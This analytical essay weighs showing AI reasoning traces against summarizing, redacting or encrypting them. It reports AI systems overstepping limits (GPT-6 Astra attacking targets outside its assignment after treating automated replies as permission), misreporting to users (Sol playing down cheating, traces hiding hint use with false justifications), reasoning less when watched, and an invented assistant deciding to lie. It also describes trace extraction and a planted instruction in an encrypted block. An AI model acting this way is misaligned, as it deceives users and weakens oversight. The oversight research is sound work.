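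Nobody seems to have told Grok to look for Musk's views. According to xAI, quoted by Willison (2025), Grok reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions of its own, but that xAI had made it, so it looked for what xAI or Musk had said. The company changed the system prompt and published the new wording. Grok's comments are roughly consistent with this account. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes one of them, "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered".

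The Grok 4 case is a clearer success for showing users the model's work than the Grok 3 case, because users exposed a fault that the company says it hadn't intended, and no confidential text leaked. But it is a weaker argument for showing *raw* reasoning, because the most convincing evidence was the list of searches, which recorded what the software did. A provider could let users discover this kind of behaviour by showing only the searches and sources. That would not have worked for Grok 3, where the revealing line was in the reasoning.

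### Why a few readers can be enough

Google defended its summaries partly by saying that very few Gemini app users read the thoughts. Low readership matters less for faults like Grok's, which recur in many conversations, because only one user has to notice the fault and post a screenshot.

The arithmetic is the same as for harmful tokens in a long trace. If each affected conversation has a one in 10,000 chance of leading to a report, the chance of at least one report is about 10% after 1,000 conversations and more than 99% after 50,000. This assumes that conversations are independent, which isn't quite true. A popular chatbot can quickly have that many affected conversations. The guess about the tyre, however, appears in only one conversation, so if that customer doesn't read the trace or doesn't see the problem, nobody will catch it.

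Developers are in between, because they see many traces from the same product and have a reason to read them. That is why some of them objected so strongly when OpenAI and Google hid the text. Willison (2025) told the Associated Press, in a comment on Grok 4, that people who buy software "don't want surprises" such as a model looking up what Musk thinks. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* adds that outside developers have few other ways to investigate a surprise. Without a model's weights, they can't use research tools to analyse its internal workings, so the trace is the closest they can get. Their products may also advise doctors or lawyers, in which case a mistake hurts more than the model provider's reputation.

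Professional investigators have also benefited from reading the reasoning, although they had access that ordinary users lack. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research led one of the independent investigations and wrote that it would have been severely hampered without transcripts of the agents' reasoning, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026).

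The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found something similar when it tested GPT-6 Astra, which sometimes attacked simulated targets outside its assignment. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Without the reasoning, this would look like an honest misunderstanding.

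A trace can also show that a model suspects it is being tested, which an answer would rarely mention. In November 2026, OpenAI examined how often six of its models wrote down this suspicion. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) reported that they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the sessions examined from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Evaluators who saw only the answers would not know that good behaviour in the test might be a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. The figures exclude any suspicions the models did not write down.

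### Experiments with readers

The Grok cases are successes that became news, so they don't show how often ordinary readers catch a mistake. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment. High-school graduates each judged whether DeepSeek-R1 had correctly answered eight difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Four of the eight answers were correct. Participants earned three dollars, plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

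The researchers randomly divided the participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the question and R1's answer. The others also saw R1's raw trace, a summary of the trace written by a second model, an argument written afterwards to support the answer, or arguments both for and against it. The problems were meant to be too hard for participants to solve but easy enough to understand when explained.

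| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | All judgments correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the raw reasoning trace accepted many more of the right answers than people who didn't, and almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. If this result holds up, seeing the raw trace improved their judgment. The paper concludes that reasoning traces are "persuasive but not informative" because they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right, but its figures don't support that for raw traces. With about 100 judgments per group on right answers, a gap this large would arise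 by chance less than one time in 30 if all the judgments were independent, but each person made several, so the result is less certain than that.

But in this study, the trace did not help people catch errors. People who had the trace rejected 46% of wrong answers, the same share as people who had only the answer.

The summary gave a smaller gain than the raw trace on right answers and did slightly better on wrong ones, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance. So the study gives little reason to think that replacing raw traces with summaries makes users much worse at spotting errors in problems like these.

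People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments for and against the answer, at a rate about 7 points below the group that saw nothing extra. Palod and colleagues treat this as the only format that improves people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. That seems too strong, because a 7-point difference would appear by chance about three times in ten in groups this small, and people who saw the raw trace were equally accurate overall. A separate model wrote the arguments after R1 had answered, so a provider could offer something similar without displaying the trace.

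Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said it did for only 56.5% of the raw traces but 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, even though a different model wrote those arguments and they had nothing to do with how R1 reached the answer. Participants accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but their judgments were more accurate when they found it unhelpful (66.7% correct, compared with 55.8%). A hard-to-follow trace may therefore be a useful warning that the model had difficulty with the question.

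An earlier experiment, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), had compatible results. In it, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious model. Explanations made them rely more on the model whether it was right or wrong, but they relied less on its wrong answers if the explanation contained inconsistencies. Links to sources also reduced reliance on wrong answers. The explanations in this study were parts of finished answers, which are usually more consistent than raw traces. The many contradictions in raw traces might make readers more wary, though in Palod's experiment readers accepted wrong answers slightly less often with summaries than with raw traces.

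People can be very good at finding an error in the reasoning when the text is short and they know there may be one. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes and had them inspect reasoning written by GPT-5 in six formats. The researchers had planted a single error in some of the texts, either a wrong calculation or a false premise. Participants picked the right step 95.5% of the time in plain step-by-step text, but only 57.1% of the time in a format that set out a plan before carrying it out. Slightly more of them preferred the plan format overall (26% against 22%).

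The planned format also led to more false alarms, 19.2% against 7.7%. Each participant judged each format only once in this part of the study, so these rates probably correspond to five and two mistakes out of 26, too few to conclude much. The difference in finding errors is larger and more convincing.

The 95.5% comes from reasoning that Lim and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to write for display, in texts averaging about four steps, so it is not a success rate for raw traces. A raw trace may run to thousands of words, many of them about approaches the model later dropped, so an error in it may have no effect on the answer. Palod's participants had about 20 minutes for eight problems, or two and a half minutes each, which is hardly enough to check a long trace line by line, and few chatbot users would spend longer.

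*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people who agreed with the model and trusted it more detected fewer errors in its reasoning. Trust may make readers careless, or people who miss an error may simply have no reason to lose trust, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations. Participants also rarely noticed missing steps. The study suggests that readers fill these in themselves, much as people do with ordinary arguments that leave a premise unstated.

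An unfaithful trace would have missing steps, so this result is a bad sign for people who want to use traces to find out what a model left out. However, none of these experiments tested whether readers notice an undisclosed instruction or planted text. Those should be much easier to spot than an error in a physics problem, because a reader needs no expertise to understand, for example, that a chatbot has just searched for its owner's opinion.

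### Hints that the trace leaves out

Readers can catch only what the model writes down. In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave two models test questions along with hints about how to answer them. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the model had mentioned the hint in its trace. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of these cases on average and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, as Exame reports.

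A model might normally answer C to a multiple-choice question but switch to B when someone adds a note that the answer key lists B. An accurate trace would include something like "the note gives B, so I'll go with that". In most cases, the trace would instead give reasons for B without mentioning the note, and a reader would think the model had reached B independently.

A mention of a hint in the trace is good evidence that the hint influenced the answer, but the lack of a mention is poor evidence that it didn't. Suppose a hint sways 20 of a model's 100 answers, and the model mentions it in 5 of those 20 traces and in none of the other 80. A user relying on these mentions would catch 5 of the swayed answers and miss 15.

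- Swayed by the hint, and the trace mentions it: 5
- Swayed by the hint, and the trace is silent: 15
- Not swayed, and the trace is silent: 80

A reader who finds the hint mentioned can be sure that it mattered. A careful reader who finds no mention learns very little, because the chance that the hint mattered falls only from 20% to 16% (15 of 95), or to about 13% for a model that mentions the hint 39% of the time when it matters.

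This also explains how the Grok cases can be genuine discoveries even though traces are so unreliable. Users happened to read traces in which the model wrote down what was influencing it. Nobody knows how many other instructions or habits affected Grok's answers without appearing in its reasoning.

In a second experiment, Anthropic's researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers and didn't mention their use of the hints. This is worse for a reader than no explanation, because the reader sees a plausible argument for a wrong answer.

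In a paper at the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argue that a hint can influence the written steps without being named in them. In the multiple-choice example, the note might lead the model to look for reasons to choose B, find some, and answer B because of them. The steps in the trace would then have helped produce the answer, even though the trace never mentions the note. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the mention test scored as faithful on other measures.

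If that's right, 25% and 39% understate how faithful the traces are, but they measure the problem for readers more accurately. A user who wants to know why the model chose B needs to know about the note, and a trace that leaves it out is misleading even if every step in it contributed to the answer. The reply matters more to researchers who want to know whether a model's written steps affect its answer, since a monitor may be able to use those steps to predict what the model will do next.

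Both models in Anthropic's experiment are now old, and no one has published figures from the same test for the main models of late 2026. The other evidence is not encouraging. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasons in fewer words when told that someone is monitoring its reasoning, and that some of its successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning. In those attacks, a reader of the raw trace would have nothing to check.

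### A monitor that did worse with the trace

A reasoning trace may also mislead the models that companies use as monitors. AISI tested this in a simulation, and Exame described the result in November 2026. GPT-6 Astra sometimes broke the rules, and a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had to flag the records that contained a violation. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the violations when it received only the log of actions, and 51% when it also received the full reasoning trace.

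The obvious explanation, though only a guess, is that reading the reasoning made the monitor less suspicious. In AISI's earlier tests, Astra had treated an automated reply as permission. A monitor that might flag the attack if it saw nothing else may decide that the model acted in good faith if it also reads "I asked, and they told me to use my judgement". According to Exame, OpenAI's system card doesn't explain why the monitor got worse or give the number of records compared.

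The test is also limited because the overseer and the model it watched belong to the same family, and AISI warns that related models may share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process full traces only with OpenAI's models, which AISI says made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. An overseer from another company might have been less easily persuaded. Exame also gives no rate of false alarms. If the overseer also flagged far fewer innocent records when it had the trace, it may have become more lenient in general rather than worse at telling violations from normal work.

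The test also involved no human readers, so it can't show that a person would miss more violations after reading a trace. In Palod's experiment, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without a trace, but they were judging exam answers, which is very different from deciding whether an agent has broken its rules.

Other results, however, support reading the trace. Exame mentions tests published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in which reading the trace helped identify problems that a monitor missed when it saw only the actions. OpenAI's 2025 work on monitorability also favoured it, though OpenAI's models at the time had much less control over their traces than Astra and may have been easier to catch this way.

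These results are compatible if a trace's value depends on its content. A monitor that reads "let's hack" in a trace has evidence that may not be visible in the actions, but a reasonable-sounding excuse in the trace can make a visible violation look acceptable.

A provider could guard against the second kind by running the monitor twice, once on the actions alone and once on the actions and the trace, and investigating any record that either run flags. In AISI's simulation, this would have missed at most 19% of the violations, because the trace could no longer stop the provider from investigating a record that the monitor had flagged from the actions alone. Running the monitor twice would cost more and probably produce more false alarms. A user can do much the same by checking the answer against its sources before opening the reasoning.

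## How summaries, redaction and encryption work, and what they lose

A provider that doesn't want to show a raw trace can cut out the dangerous passages, have a second model summarize the trace, or return it as an encrypted block that the customer can't read. An invented example shows how much these filters differ. Someone tells the bicycle shop's assistant that they have lost the key to their lock and need to get it off. The assistant reasons:

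> The user lost their key and wants the lock off. It sounds like the Torvan 3, but it could be the 2. The 3 has a weak hinge that a cheap tool can open in a minute. The user might be a thief, though. The lock is registered to Marta Lind, and this is someone else. I shouldn't explain the hinge. I could just say the lock isn't in our records, which is easier than asking about the name. I'll do that, then ask for proof of purchase.

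In its final answer, the assistant claims the lock isn't in the shop's records and offers to remove it for anyone who brings proof of purchase.

Knowing about the weak hinge would help a thief, and the name is another customer's personal data, so there are good reasons to hide both. But an honest customer would benefit from knowing that the assistant wasn't sure which lock they had, and the shop would want to know that its assistant had decided to lie. An ideal filter would remove only the hinge and the name. The table shows what a reader would probably see with real filters.

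| Filter | Weak hinge | Owner's name | Doubt about the lock | Plan to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw trace) | Visible | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Redaction of one passage | Hidden | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Redaction from the hinge onwards | Hidden | Hidden | Visible | Hidden |
| Summary | Probably hidden | Uncertain | Probably lost | Uncertain |
| Encrypted block only | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

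### Redaction

A provider redacts a trace by running a classifier to find harmful material and replacing that material with a notice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's notice read "the rest of the thought process is not available for this response", which suggests that the display stopped at the harmful passage and didn't resume. A chat application that shows reasoning as the model writes it can't take back words the user has already read, so stopping early is the cautious choice. In the lock example, stopping early would also hide the plan to lie.

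The model could still use the hidden passage. Anthropic encrypted such material instead of deleting it because thinking about something harmful may help a model reach a harmless answer. Anthropic's API still has a separate type of encrypted block for reasoning withheld on safety grounds. Developers who use outside tools with the model have to send these blocks back unchanged, and Anthropic warns that software that keeps only the ordinary reasoning blocks will silently drop them.

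Redaction reduces the exposure of dangerous technical detail only as far as the classifier can detect it, and guard models are weak on reasoning traces. It does little to protect personal data or a deployer's secrets, which these classifiers don't treat as unsafe. An attacker can still read most of the reasoning behind a refusal, and learns from the redaction notice that the filter flagged something.

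Redaction hides less from readers than the other filters do. Readers still get the model's own words outside the gaps, and they know that something was removed. But the gaps fall where the model was handling dangerous material, which is what a safety researcher would most like to read.

### Summaries

According to Anthropic, the second model that summarizes Claude's reasoning preserves the key ideas and adds so little delay that customers can receive the summary piece by piece as the model writes it. But if the second model starts before the trace is complete, the summary may be less accurate because it may include ideas that the reasoning model later drops.

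OpenAI also has its summarizer block harmful content, but doesn't report how often such content gets through. No company seems to publish this rate for its current models.

Even without blocking, a summary should expose less dangerous detail than the trace, because summarizing removes most details. Secrets are harder to keep out, since a secret may be the main subject of the reasoning. If the model spent its whole trace checking a password, an accurate summary may well mention it. That may be why summaries of Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning often contained secrets that its answers withheld. Summaries can still help attackers, too. The researchers who defeated o1's safeguards with imitated reasoning had only its summaries to imitate.

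### Anthropic's settings in late 2026

Instead of the raw trace, developers who use Claude can choose a summary, only short progress updates (still in testing), or no text. The default is no text on 14 models, from Opus 4.7 to the newest.

Anthropic says the main advantage of returning no text is speed, because the answer begins sooner. The price stays the same, so a developer who never changes the setting pays for the reasoning without seeing even the summary they could have had.

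The summaries have also become less detailed. On Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, the first few lines are longer and more specific, which Anthropic says particularly helps developers refine their prompts. Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning is summarized from the first word.

Progress updates are only a partial substitute. The customer receives a summary of each update, usually a sentence or two. The models write fewer updates when they work at higher effort or make many tool calls in a row, and a person supervising an agent needs updates most during those long tasks.

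When a Claude model refuses a request to put its reasoning into the answer, the API labels the refusal "reasoning_extraction". Filters like this can block innocent users' requests. The software developer Armin Ronacher asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra to check the spelling in *What Is Reasoning* (Ronacher, 2026), his blog post about how reasoning works. OpenAI's safety filters blocked the request, so he used Kimi, a Chinese model, instead. Ronacher regrets that companies hide traces, though he thinks their length and confusing style are probably a good reason to keep them out of what users normally see.

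### What a summary can leave out

A summary of the lock example might read like this:

> The customer has lost the key to a lock. I considered whether they own it and decided to ask for proof of purchase.

Both sentences are true, but they leave out the uncertainty about the lock and the decision to lie. The reader has no reason to suspect that anything is missing, whereas redaction would have left a visible gap.

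Measuring how often summaries misrepresent the reasoning requires both the trace and its summary, and normally only the provider has both. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) recovered hidden traces from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's commercial models. They were studying security, but they noticed a "considerable number" of such summaries.

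In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 had to solve a geometry problem from a mathematics competition. The summary describes an orderly calculation that starts with the law of cosines. In the recovered trace, the model first recognises the problem and states the correct answer, 60. It then works out two of the lengths, stops to try to remember the published answer, considers some other numbers and decides to calculate after all. A reader of the summary would think the model had calculated the answer, when it had at least partly remembered it. This matters to anyone who uses such problems to measure how well models reason.

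Some of the traces that Panfilov and colleagues recovered from GPT-5 were barely legible strings of fragments. A fluent summary would also hide this illegibility, which can be a warning sign.

This evidence is thin because Panfilov and colleagues didn't count the misleading summaries and had no original traces to compare with their recovered text. But the recovered text's length closely matched the number of tokens the companies billed for, which suggests that most of it was accurate.

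A provider could quite easily test how much its summaries leave out. It could collect traces in which people have marked every serious doubt, mistake and plan to deceive, run its summarizer on them, and count how many of the marked items a reader could still find. It would also have to report the harmful details that remain in the summaries, because a summarizer that repeated the whole trace would keep every marked item.

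### Encrypted blocks

A language model doesn't retain anything between requests, so it can continue from its earlier reasoning only if it receives that reasoning again as input. Most providers encrypt the trace and send it to the customer, whose software returns it with the next message. This avoids storing every trace on the provider's own servers, which would take a lot of space. When the encrypted trace comes back, the provider's server decrypts it and gives the text to the model. The encrypted trace includes a code that no longer matches if anyone changes the contents, so the server can reject a forged trace.

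If the bicycle shop received only an encrypted block and the final answer, neither the shop nor its customer could read about the hinge or Marta Lind. Full withholding is therefore the strongest protection against all three hazards of display, but it also reduces oversight the most. The shop could not find out that its assistant had lied about the records unless it checked the answer against them itself, or the provider detected the lie through monitoring and told the shop.

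The block itself is still in the shop's files, and it contains Marta Lind's name. The shop can't see the name or search for it, and can delete it only by deleting the whole block.

### What the blocks contained

In August 2026, Panfilov and colleagues showed that people could recover encrypted traces from all three companies' models without breaking the encryption. This was possible because an encrypted block still worked outside the conversation and account that had produced it, so people could recover other users' reasoning as well as their own.

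Programmers often publish logs of their sessions with AI agents, and many of these logs contain encrypted blocks. The researchers collected 6,708 such sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face and recovered 315,320 blocks of reasoning. They then used a language model to search for private information, which turned up in 1,028 blocks, or 0.3%. Because a long session can contain many blocks, a higher share of sessions, 4.9%, had at least one leak.

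The main count is 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords and access keys, although the paper's totals vary with what they include. Some of the personal information belonged to invented people in test scenarios. Sessions from real users contained, among other things:

- 62 API keys, which give access to paid online services
- 33 passwords
- 24 access tokens
- 30 personal email addresses
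- 130 names and 36 postal addresses

The researchers recovered 704 items from the model's reasoning in real users' conversations, and 64 of them did not appear in the visible text. The model may have taken those 64 from its stored memory of the user, or the user may have removed them from the readable text before publishing it.

Asking an agent to remove private data sometimes backfired, because the model often listed the values it had to remove in its hidden reasoning. GPT-5.2 Codex did this with the access keys in a project that its user wanted to publish. The user could then check the readable text, find no keys and publish the log with the keys still in the encrypted part. Panfilov and colleagues advise deleting all reasoning blocks before publishing a session that involved private information.

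Encryption also gave attackers somewhere to hide instructions. In a test, the researchers planted a harmful instruction in an encrypted block, and a model that continued from the block obeyed it. A person who resumed someone else's published session could not have seen the instruction beforehand.

One finding supports the case for hiding traces. In an example with Claude Opus 4.8, the hidden reasoning described known weaknesses of easily stolen cars, while the answer only advised manufacturers on making cars more secure. So in at least one of 2026's main commercial models, the trace can leak information that the answer leaves out, although one example isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

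### How the companies responded

The cryptographer Matthew Green told the companies in May 2026 that blocks worked outside their original context. According to Panfilov and colleagues, Green says the companies did not acknowledge any security implications. They did acknowledge the fuller report that summer, and afterwards the researchers could no longer repeat their attacks.

Anthropic spokesman Michael Aciman said the researchers had not obtained encryption keys, entered the company's infrastructure or taken personal data from its systems, according to Assodigitale's *Ricercatori estraggono il ragionamento nascosto dei modelli IA*. That seems to be correct, but a programmer whose password was in a public log would still have been at risk.

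Anthropic then limited where a block can be used. Its *Preserved thinking* describes two checks. The API compares the conversation before a block with the one that produced it, and returns an error if the messages, the system prompt or the tools have changed. It also checks that the block comes from the same account or a linked one. If it doesn't, the API drops the block and the model continues without it.

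| Claude models | Conversation check applies to | Account check |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | All API accounts | Yes |
| Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Accounts created since 31 August 2026 | Yes |
| Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 | Accounts created since 31 August 2026 | None listed |

Anthropic says the account check helps protect private information in a leaked log and makes it harder for people to keep using blocks they have collected after the company bans their account. The check protects less against colleagues, because Anthropic automatically links accounts in the same organisation.

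The conversation check creates extra work for honest developers. Many programs shorten a long conversation as it grows, insert reminders or change the available tools, and any of these edits can now cause errors. Developers can drop the affected blocks to avoid the errors, but the model then works without its earlier reasoning and may use many more tokens. Anthropic has built replacements for the most common edits.

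OpenAI also strengthened the separation between users, organisations and families of models. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the newer protections drop any reasoning that follows an edited message and scan the model's requests to outside tools for leaked reasoning. In the company's tests with automated attackers, attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

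These are large improvements if they hold outside OpenAI's tests. If someone made 16,000 attempts, each with the average chance of success, they would recover 8,640 traces at 54.0% but only 32 at 0.2%. That reduction would ruin an attempt to collect training data for another model, which requires many traces. It would do less to protect a secret in one particular trace, since an attacker willing to try a few thousand times would probably still get it.

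OpenAI's August fixes missed another way to recover reasoning, which Xint, a company that looks for security flaws, found in a feature that compresses long conversations. OpenAI fixed it on 23 October and paid Xint $6,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*.

Some risk will probably remain as long as models reuse their reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues argue that encrypted reasoning can only be "semi-hidden", because the model that continues the conversation has to read it and someone may get that model to repeat it. They recommend that people never treat an encrypted block as a safe place for secrets. Providers could keep the traces on their own servers and give customers only a reference number, which would protect published logs but cost more to run. They could also delete the reasoning after every answer, which would leave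 nothing to steal, but the model would then have to reason from scratch each time.

### Why a rival wants the trace

The companies were mainly responding to distillation, in which a "student" model is trained on the output of a "teacher" model. A final answer gives the student only the teacher's conclusion. A trace also shows how the teacher divided the problem, which approaches it dropped and how it found its mistakes, so the student can learn the method step by step.

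Hiding the raw trace doesn't prevent distillation, and publishing summaries makes it easier, because even an approximate trace is useful for training. Panfilov and colleagues describe an experiment in which another team reconstructed plausible traces from the visible answers and summaries of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. A small model trained on the reconstructions solved 76.0% of the problems in a standard mathematics test, compared with 68.4% for one trained on the answers alone.

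Companies often distill their own models to make cheaper versions, which is uncontroversial. The safety argument is about people who distill a model without permission. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a student model can learn the original's abilities without its safeguards. Some of these safeguards, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests, are outside the model, so a student couldn't learn them from its outputs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes the same argument and calls the use of reasoning traces one of the most urgent forms of the problem.

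This argument also applies to traces that contain nothing harmful. OpenAI's models help people write programs and defend networks, and a student model that learns these skills may be able to use them for attacks. Even if a filter removed every dangerous passage, the student could still learn the skills from what remained.

OpenAI tested this by training copies of one student model on a teacher's work in programming and defensive security. Some copies received the exact traces, and others only what a customer can see, including summaries. After the first stage of training, the copies with exact traces usually did better on cyber security tests. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that after further training, they did better only at the largest computing budget tested and worse at smaller ones. OpenAI concluded that protecting the traces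 can limit the spread of dangerous abilities.

The result is more mixed than that conclusion suggests. A serious attacker might well pay for the largest budget, so the remaining advantage could matter. But students that never saw a raw trace learned enough from the visible material to win at the smaller budgets, so hiding traces may slow the spread of these abilities without preventing it.

People are almost certainly trying to collect reasoning traces. Anthropic said in September 2026 that at least seven Chinese companies had secretly extracted abilities from Claude. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. Anthropic says Alibaba got Claude to write out its reasoning and trained its Qwen models on the result. In February, Anthropic had counted 16 million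 exchanges across three companies. It also says that Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi, recovered Claude's reasoning from saved encrypted blocks, so the weakness that Panfilov and colleagues reported was probably already being exploited.

Outsiders can't check most of these accusations. OpenAI reported a similar campaign in July and linked its core to people associated with Moonshot, but it offered no hard evidence, according to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026). Moonshot has denied that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. When Panfilov's team put 90 questions to several models, Kimi K3 resembled Claude the most, which fits the accusation but doesn't prove it.

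### Is safety a pretext?

Hiding traces also protects the companies' business, as they acknowledge. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says competitors can use distillation to acquire powerful abilities "in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost" of developing them. OpenAI cites both intellectual property and safety as concerns. Some supporters of these restrictions are concerned mainly with the United States' strategic position, rather than safety or profit. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, calls distillation a strategic vulnerability because it helps Chinese developers keep up.

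O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to follow what their agents are doing. He accepts that traces aren't always reliable, but says they are often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. Without them, a company may discover the problem only after the agent has deleted or broken something. On this view, the policy moves a risk from the model's developer to its customers. OpenAI can still run its own monitors on the hidden text, but a customer knows better than OpenAI what an agent was supposed to do.

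Panfilov and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They see some benefit in letting a model think about harmful things without showing the user those thoughts. But, commercial reasons aside, they think giving users the unredacted reasoning would be safer, because many more people could then look for problems.

Their conclusion leaves out too much. The danger that a copied model will lack safeguards is a safety concern even if it also suits the companies. There is some evidence for it, since OpenAI's study found at least some transfer of cyber skills. The size of the danger is much less certain, and depends on whether the copiers could have developed the same abilities anyway and on how weak their own safeguards are. Assodigitale quotes one expert, Kyle Miller, who doubts how much difference distillation makes.

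The companies hide even the reasoning used to find a greatest common divisor, so harmful content can't be the whole explanation. If it were, they could redact the harmful passages and show the rest, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But a company would hide everything whether it feared unsafe copies or cheap competitors, so we can't tell from the policy which fear matters more.

Providers could also reduce the conflict by changing the traces. Choraria, Savani and Varshney (2026) work on methods that alter the displayed reasoning so that a student model learns less from it, without making the original model perform worse. A provider could then show users more text without giving so much to its rivals. But users read the reasoning to find out what the model considered, and text altered to mislead another model might mislead them too.

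How companies treat older models would be a better test of their motives. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers might eventually stop encrypting the reasoning of models that are no longer among the most capable. Such traces would be of little use to rivals or to anyone who wanted to copy dangerous skills. Anthropic's rule against returning raw reasoning still covers Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is more than a year old. The company could defend this by pointing to harmful passages and leaked secrets, but redaction might partly solve those problems.

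## How much to show to which reader

A provider choosing between a raw trace, a summary and nothing has to weigh what the reader gains against the harm the text could do. Let *B* be the oversight benefit of the raw trace, which is the value of the mistakes and misbehaviour its reader can catch because of it. Let *H* be the harm the trace adds beyond what the reader could obtain anyway, for example from a textbook or another model. A summary keeps a share *s* of the benefit and a share *l* of the harm. (This *l* describes the summary, not how often refusals leak.) The options are then worth:

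- Raw trace: *B* − *H*
- Summary: *sB* − *lH*
- Nothing: 0

Raw display beats a summary only if

(1 − *s*)*B* > (1 − *l*)*H*

The left side is the benefit the summary loses, and the right side is the harm it prevents.

Suppose, with invented values, that *B* = 10, *s* = 0.7 and *l* = 0.1. If *H* is 4, the raw trace is worth 10 − 4 = 6 and the summary is worth 7 − 0.4 = 6.6, so the summary is better, although showing the raw trace is still better than showing nothing. If *H* is 2, the raw trace is better, at 8 against 6.8. The two are equal when *H* is about 3.3. The raw trace is worse than nothing when *H* is above 10, and the summary is worse than nothing when *H* is above 70.

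In this example, how much benefit the summary keeps matters more than how well it filters. A perfect filter (*l* = 0) would move the switching point only from 3.3 to 3, but a summary that kept 90% of the benefit would move it to 1.1. A summary is also worth showing only if it removes a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. One that kept 70% of both would be worth 70% of *B* − *H*, which is worse than the raw trace if *B* − *H* is positive and worse than showing nothing if it's negative.

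### Measurements and guesses

Researchers have measured part of *B*, but mostly for automated monitors. According to Forkast, AISI found monitors significantly more reliable when they read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning than when they saw only its actions. Sol often described a strategy as cheating in its reasoning and then played it down or left it out when reporting to users. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the datasets OpenAI uses for such tests, so outsiders can run the tests on any model whose traces they can read. But *B* isn't always positive, since GPT-6.2 Astra missed more violations when it also had the trace.

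In the exam experiment with DeepSeek-R1, raw traces raised the share of correct judgments by 6.6 percentage points and summaries raised it by 2.4, which would put *s* at about 0.36. Each group had only 25 people, so this estimate is close to a guess. No company publishes *l* for its current summaries.

For *H*, there are leak rates for open-weight models and one small experiment on attacks, but nobody has measured the resulting harm. It's also hard to establish what a reader could obtain elsewhere. Open-weight models give a rough idea, because anyone can run them and read their traces. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that Kimi K3 trails the leading US models in cyber capabilities, so the US models' traces might still teach an attacker something new. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, applies similar reasoning to model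 theft. It exempts a model from its security commitments if some open-weight model is more capable.

Comparing *B* with *H* is a moral judgment as much as a calculation, so better measurements wouldn't settle how much to show. *B* consists largely of common, modest gains, such as a programmer finding a fault sooner, while *H* includes a tiny chance of something terrible.

### Four settings

The table applies the comparison to four settings, again with invented numbers. The company assistant has two rows because the customer and the company are different readers.

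| Setting | *B* | *H* | *s* | *l* | Raw | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics tutor | 5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| General chatbot with dangerous knowledge | 10 | 40 | 0.7 | 0.1 | −30 | 3 |
| Company assistant, read by a customer | 5 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −1 | −1.1 |
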